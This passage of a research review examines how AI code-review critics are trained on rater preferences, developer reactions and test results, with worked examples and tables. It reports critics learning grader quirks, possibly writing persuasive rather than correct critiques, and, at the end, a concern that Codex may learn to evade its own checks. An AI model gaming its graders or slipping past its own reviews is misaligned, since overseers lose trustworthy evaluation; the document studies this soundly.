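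Raters' working conditions could also create shared biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change what raters prefer, and that averaging might not remove the change if it persistently pushed judgments in one direction. They haven't yet tested this. McAleese and colleagues raise a related concern about critics that assist raters. A critic may correct some human biases, but it may also introduce new ones shared by every rater who reads its critiques.

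Checking whether raters agree can't reveal such a bias, because raters who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

### Which quantities researchers have measured

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chance of spotting a hallucinated bug, $d$ | Measured for wrong programs and answers, but only indirectly for critiques |
| Reward for a believed report, $b$, and penalty for a false one, $h$ | OpenAI collected relevant ratings but published no estimate |
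| Chance that a comment is correct | Measured for several AI reviewers |
| Chance that an author accepts a comment | Measured in many live projects |
| Time saved, time to check and cost of a false alarm | OpenAI published the formula without figures |
| Disagreement between raters | Measured, including for CriticGPT |
| Shared bias | Measured for agreement with false beliefs, but not for confident tone or ready-made fixes in critiques |

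Researchers could measure the first two rows in a single experiment. They would write false bug reports, run the code to confirm that the bugs don't exist, and add the reports to one of two identical copies of each critique. The share of raters who marked the added reports as false would give $d$. Researchers could then estimate $b$ and $h$ by comparing the overall scores of the two versions, separately for raters who believed the reports and those who didn't.

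## Training critics on preferences, developer reactions and test results

Engineers have trained critics on paid raters' preferences, developers' reactions and the results of running tests. The projects used different models and code, so their scores can't be compared directly. But each project shows how one kind of reward changes what a critic reports.

### Preferences on code with planted bugs

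Most of the preference judgments used to train CriticGPT concerned code into which the raters had just inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues asked these contractors to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The researchers updated the AI critic twice during data collection, so many of the later bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

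A contractor might change `>=` to `>` in a correct `shipping_fee` function and note that an order of exactly 50 euros now incurs the fee. The contractor who inserted each bug then ranked several critiques of the altered program and recorded whether each one caught the bug.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without this step, using only comparisons between critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs. Raters agreed less often when they had no reference bug, so the reward model learned from noisier choices, which the researchers suspect caused the worse results.

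That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Many of ChatGPT's answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of unaltered code give a critic fewer examples of a serious bug being caught. Leaving out the altered code also removed most of the training data. The paper gives no figures for the drop, and GPT-4, rather than people, filled in the rating form for these critics.

Training on planted bugs also helped CriticGPT catch ChatGPT's own mistakes. On these, it had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary ChatGPT data. The researchers estimated that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

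However, CriticGPT also learned which bugs contractors tend to plant. It came to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, probably because comments about them would seldom match the reference bug and raise a critique's rating. A rater might also mark such comments down as nitpicks. If contractors hardly ever planted slow code, for example, a critic would gain little by learning to report it.

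The reward model did learn something about whether problems were real. When CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, the researchers checked the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first. Those critiques were more likely to have found a real problem and less likely to have hallucinated one, which would not be expected if the reward model had learned only about style.

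### Searching for a longer critique

After preference training, CriticGPT was cautious. It made fewer claims than ChatGPT and more of them were true, but its critiques were sometimes less comprehensive on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution and partly to the fact that it was trained less than ChatGPT. To recover some missed problems, they added a search that runs each time CriticGPT reviews a program.

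1. The search inserts the marker that opens a quotation from the code. This forces CriticGPT to pick a passage and comment on it. CriticGPT writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search opens another quotation at the end of each of these two, and CriticGPT writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques. The reward model again picks the best two.
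4. The third step happens three times in all, so the total is $4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28$ critiques.
5. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \text{bonus} \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

The table applies the last step to three critiques of `shipping_fee`, with invented reward scores. Each comment quotes one passage.

| Critique | Reward score | Total, no bonus | Total, bonus 0.2 | Total, bonus 0.5 |
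|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary error only | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Boundary error and constants | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.8** | 2.4 |
| All four comments, including the false crash | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | **2.8** |

With no length bonus, the search picks only the correct bug report. A large bonus makes it also include the nitpick and the hallucinated bug, because they add length. The extra comments contain nothing important here, but they might in a program with several bugs.

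McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five comments per critique. Raters found the longer critiques more comprehensive, but also found more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs in them. The researchers used the four-comment setting for most of their results, but said they didn't know which balance would help raters most.

The search couldn't replace the training. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same search and the same reward model, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques made fewer false claims than the search produced at any setting, for the same level of comprehensiveness.

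The researchers had told raters to value comprehensive critiques, but the critic trained on those ratings still reported too little for their purposes, so they had to add a separate bonus for length.

### Predicting which comments developers reject

Developers' reactions can help train a critic only if they follow a pattern a model can learn. Lin and colleagues tested this by having models predict whether a developer would reject a CodeRabbit comment. Each model was given the comment, sometimes with the code change, but not the developer's reply. Some models received only instructions, while others were first trained on about 30,800 comments whose replies GPT-5.1 had labelled. The researchers tested the models on 297 comments they had labelled by hand.

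They scored the predictions by F1, which for precision $P$ and recall $R$ is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A useful comparison is a rule that predicts rejection every time. Its recall is 100%, and its precision is the share $p$ of test comments that developers rejected, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The paper doesn't give $p$ for the test comments, but it can be estimated from the results for ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text. The ModernBERT versions predicted rejection for almost every comment and were right 51–53% of the time, so $p$ is probably about 52%. It can't be much above 53%, because there would then be too few other comments to account for ModernBERT's mistakes. With $p = 0.52$, the rule scores

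$$\frac{2 \times 0.52}{1 + 0.52} \approx 68\%.$$

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict rejection | About 52% | 100% | About 68% |
| ModernBERT, trained, four versions | 51–53% | 94–96% | 66–68% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, comment only | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, comment and code | 68% | 87% | 76% |
| CodeLlama-70B, untrained | 52% | 84% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, untrained, four versions | 54–63% | 3–15% | 6–24% |

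ModernBERT had therefore learned almost nothing except that developers often reject comments. CodeLlama-70B, the best of the untrained models, did worse than the fixed rule. GPT-5.1's scores look very poor because it seldom predicted rejection, which lowers F1 sharply. If the 52% figure is right, GPT-5.1 and ModernBERT were each correct about half the time, though GPT-5.1 predicted that developers would accept nearly everything and ModernBERT predicted that they would reject nearly everything.

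Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, did find a pattern and was right about 72% of the time. That figure is probably a little high, because this was the best of 40 combinations tried on the same 297 comments. Seeing the code raised the model's F1 by only about two points, so most of what it learned must have come from the comment's text, such as its subject or wording, rather than from checking whether the claim was true.

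Lin and colleagues suggest using such a model as a filter to stop unwelcome comments from reaching developers. Out of every 100 comments like those in the test, developers would reject about 52 and accept or discuss about 48. The filter would block 45 of the first group and 21 of the second. About 27 of the remaining 34 comments would be welcome, raising the share of welcome comments from 48% to about 80%. But developers would also lose 44% of the comments they would have wanted, which an acceptance rate would not show.

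### Filters trained on developers' reactions

Atlassian uses a filter of this kind, called a "comment ranker". In a post about it, the company describes training ModernBERT on more than 53,000 comments from its AI reviewer, each labelled by whether somebody later changed the line it was attached to. The ranker predicts the chance of such a change, and the AI reviewer posts only comments that score above a threshold. The ranker's input includes the comment's text but not the code, so it would give "an order of exactly 50 euros pays the fee" the same score whether the code used `>` or `>=`.

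Atlassian credits the ranker with helping to raise the resolution rate to 40–45%, close to the rate for human comments, without reducing how much of the code the AI reviewer covered. But when Atlassian extended the AI reviewer from a few of its projects to all of them, the rate fell from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after the company retrained the ranker on comments from the new projects. The first version had probably learned some habits of the original teams that other teams didn't share.

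Before the ranker runs, another language model removes comments that don't fit the code change (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *RovoDev Code Reviewer*). The AI reviewer wrote more than 54,000 comments over a year. Developers changed the code after 38.7% of them, compared with 44.5% of human comments. Human reviewers wrote 35.6% fewer comments once they had the AI reviewer. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues count this as a lighter workload, though it could also mean that people looked less closely.

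Neither account reports how many real bugs the ranker blocks. It may block some, because its training labels count a comment as a failure if the developer fixed the bug in another file. Atlassian may also select comments by subject. Its product page, *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, says the tool targets what developers most often act on, and names readability, bugs and maintainability. It doesn't name design, the type of comment Atlassian's developers had resolved least often.

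Meta used developers' reactions to train the critic itself. *A Note on Code Quality Score* describes how the company's engineers first trained a version of its Llama 3.1 model on about 5,000 code changes with human review comments. Developers then tried this critic on about 1,500 changes, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each issue it raised and explaining why. They were more willing to do this than to compare two reviews. Meta trained a second model, the judge, to imitate their feedback and score issues from 0 to 10.

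The engineers then used the judge in place of the developers. The judge scored many issues from the first critic, and the engineers paired high-scoring issues with low-scoring ones of the same type. They trained the critic on 8,400 such pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred outputs more likely without a separate reward model. Finally, the judge and a set of handwritten rules filtered the critic's output.

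The engineers tested each stage against issues that two engineers had agreed on for about 80 code changes.

| Version | Issues raised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 138 | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| Trained on human comments | 130 | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Trained on the judge's preferences only | 103 | 14.6% | 7.8% |
| Trained on human comments, then preferences | 131 | 13.5% | 9.3% |
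| The same critic, with the judge and rules as filters | About 3 | 78.2% | 1.2% |

The paper doesn't give the last count, but it follows from the other figures. They imply that the list contained about 190 issues, so a recall of 1.2% is about two issues. At 78.2% precision, the filtered critic must have raised about three in total.

Training changed the critic only slightly, while the filters removed nearly all of its comments, so the high precision depends on the handful that remained. The list of issues also came from three other AI models, so some comments counted as false may have been correct but missing from the list. The judge was also poor at predicting developers' reactions. It correctly predicted a thumbs-up or thumbs-down 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model and 50% for guessing. With 200 test cases, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

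The critic trained only on the judge's preferences raised a quarter fewer issues than the untrained model. This surprised Meta's engineers, who had no good explanation for it. Each training example compared one issue with one other, so nothing in the examples rewarded raising fewer issues.

Meta deliberately favored precision because its developers wanted valid comments and didn't mind if the critic missed some issues. The critic looks for code-quality issues such as duplicated logic, so missing one usually does little harm. The same filters would be much harder to justify in a tool meant to catch security bugs.

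### Judging a critique by the revision it produces

A critic can also learn from what happens to the code after its critique. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) introduced MultiCritique, a method that falls between training on preferences and training on test results. It starts with pairs of critiques, one of them preferred. Four models use the critiques to write 32 revisions of the original answer, and a pair stays in the training data only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. For mathematics, "better" means more correct final answers. For other tasks, including code, it means higher scores from a reward model, which predicts what people like.

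Training on the surviving pairs raised GPT-4's average rating of the critiques from 5.7 to 6.1 out of 10, but the share of mathematics and coding answers that were correct after revision stayed at 19.3%. The paper attributes this to instability in measuring revisions. An equally plausible explanation is that the critic had learned to write more persuasive critiques. When the pairs were not filtered, GPT-4's rating fell to 4.8 and the share of correct revisions to 18.8%.

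Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic without human preferences. The critic reads a programming problem and an attempted solution, but no test results, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model, the reviser, uses the critique to rewrite the solution. The critique scores one point if the new solution passes every test and zero otherwise.

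Few critiques from an untrained critic lead to a correct revision, so training has two stages. In the first, the critic imitates critiques that a model wrote with access to test results, such as the error message from a failed test. In the second, it writes several critiques of the same solution, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If one critique in a group of four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.7$, and the others get about −0.6. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that problem.

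The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as both critic and reviser. Without any critique, it solved 7.9% of CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. In the table, "repaired" and "broken" are shares of all problems.

| Critic | Repaired | Broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| After the first stage (imitation) | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
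| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| After the second stage (test results) | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| The same critic, five rounds of revision | 9.2% | 0.9% | 16.2% |

In the second stage of training, the critic improved mostly because its advice led the reviser to break less correct code. The share of problems solved rose by 3.4 percentage points, with 2.2 from fewer breakages and 1.2 from more repairs. The gain over the untrained critic was also 3.4 points, but about 2.4 of those came from more repairs. The critic's advice led the reviser to break about 38% of already correct solutions after the first stage and about 11% after the second. GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs, but the trained critic's critiques led to a higher share solved because they caused fewer breakages.

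As a reward signal, test results have an advantage over human approval. A human rater may believe a hallucinated bug, but if the reviser tries to fix it and breaks the program, the tests fail and the critique gets no reward.

Many false claims do no such damage, though. Suppose that the tests for `shipping_fee` include an order of exactly 50 euros.

| Critique | What the reviser does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
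| Reports the boundary error | Changes `>` to `>=` | 1 |
| Reports the boundary error and the false crash | Changes `>` to `>=` and adds a needless check for empty orders | 1 |
| "Rewrite this from the description" | Writes a correct function | 1 |
| Suggests `price` and named constants | Tidies the code | 0 |

The hallucinated bug brings no penalty, because the needless check is harmless. The vague request to start again gets the same reward as the precise bug report, even though a human author would learn nothing from the request. A sound maintainability suggestion gets no reward. If the tests leave out orders of exactly 50 euros, the original function already passes, so reporting the boundary error gets no more reward than praising the code.

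The trained critic's critiques led to much larger rewrites than the untrained critic's did. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, 16.6% of the revised solutions exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the originals, though more of the revised solutions were correct overall. Xie and colleagues take the large rewrites as a sign that the critic recommends major changes when they are necessary. That may be right for competition problems, but code authors on live projects often reject comments as out of scope, and the critic's reward does not penalize asking for too much.

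Like other scores based on revised code, the reward depends on the reviser. When GPT-4o revised the code, the trained critic raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one. That gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped there. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises that the models mostly solved at the first attempt, the trained critic made little difference with either reviser.

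*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a coder and a critic together, as two small add-ons to the same language model. The coder's reward depends on whether its program passes hidden tests. The critic writes a critique and a score between 0 and 1. Because it trains on the coder's latest programs, it can keep up as the coder's mistakes change, which a critic trained on a fixed set of planted bugs can't do.

### Separate reviewers for training and for people

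Trębacz and colleagues argue that a reviewer used to grade code during a model's training should differ from one that people use. The training reviewer should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, because no person has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task. A reviewer for people should favour precision to keep their trust, and it has to infer what the code's author intended. OpenAI therefore treats reviewing for people as a separate task when it trains Codex.

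There is good evidence that developers want precision. Meta's developers asked for it, and Atlassian built its filter to provide it. But the filters in those examples, and the one that Lin and colleagues proposed, show how easily a company can filter too much. Developers can complain about false comments, but they can't complain about the comments a filter removed because they never see them.

The case for recall is less clear. Suppose a grader gives a program one point if it finds no bug and zero if it finds one. It flags a share $s$ of buggy programs and a share $f$ of correct ones. Correct programs then earn $1 - f$ on average and buggy ones earn $1 - s$, so the reward for writing correct code is

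$$(1 - f) - (1 - s) = s - f.$$

A grader that flags 95% of buggy programs and 40% of correct ones gives the same reward for correctness, 0.55, as one that flags 60% of buggy programs and 5% of correct ones. By this measure, a false alarm is as bad as a missed bug.

Recall matters more when the missed bugs are all of one kind. If a grader never detects boundary errors, a program with a boundary error scores as well as a correct one, and training does nothing to remove the error. CriticGPT's tendency to omit rare types of error would therefore be a serious flaw in a grader. Random false alarms mostly slow training down, but consistent false alarms on one kind of correct code teach the model to avoid writing it. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that a model may become overly cautious or stylised to score well with its grader.

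Xie and colleagues' experiment gives some reason not to tolerate false alarms when a model uses critiques to revise its code. In the second stage of training, their critic improved more by breaking fewer correct solutions than by fixing more wrong ones. This doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, which is about a grader that scores code rather than one that guides revisions. McAleese and colleagues described a direct test, in which they would collect training data with critics at several levels of precision and recall and compare the results, but they considered it too expensive.

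One model can provide different balances of precision and recall, so that need alone doesn't require two. CriticGPT's search can shift the balance by changing one number, and Codex can shift it through its instructions. A stronger reason to use separate models for grading during training and reviewing finished code is that the bugs that survive training would be the ones the grader misses, and the same model would miss them again when reviewing the code for people.

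OpenAI's Codex writes code and reviews it with the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and checked how many of them Codex found again. Codex consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in its own, and the share fell faster for its own code when it had less time to think. Codex may tend to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, or the bugs left in its code may be harder to find. The researchers say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.
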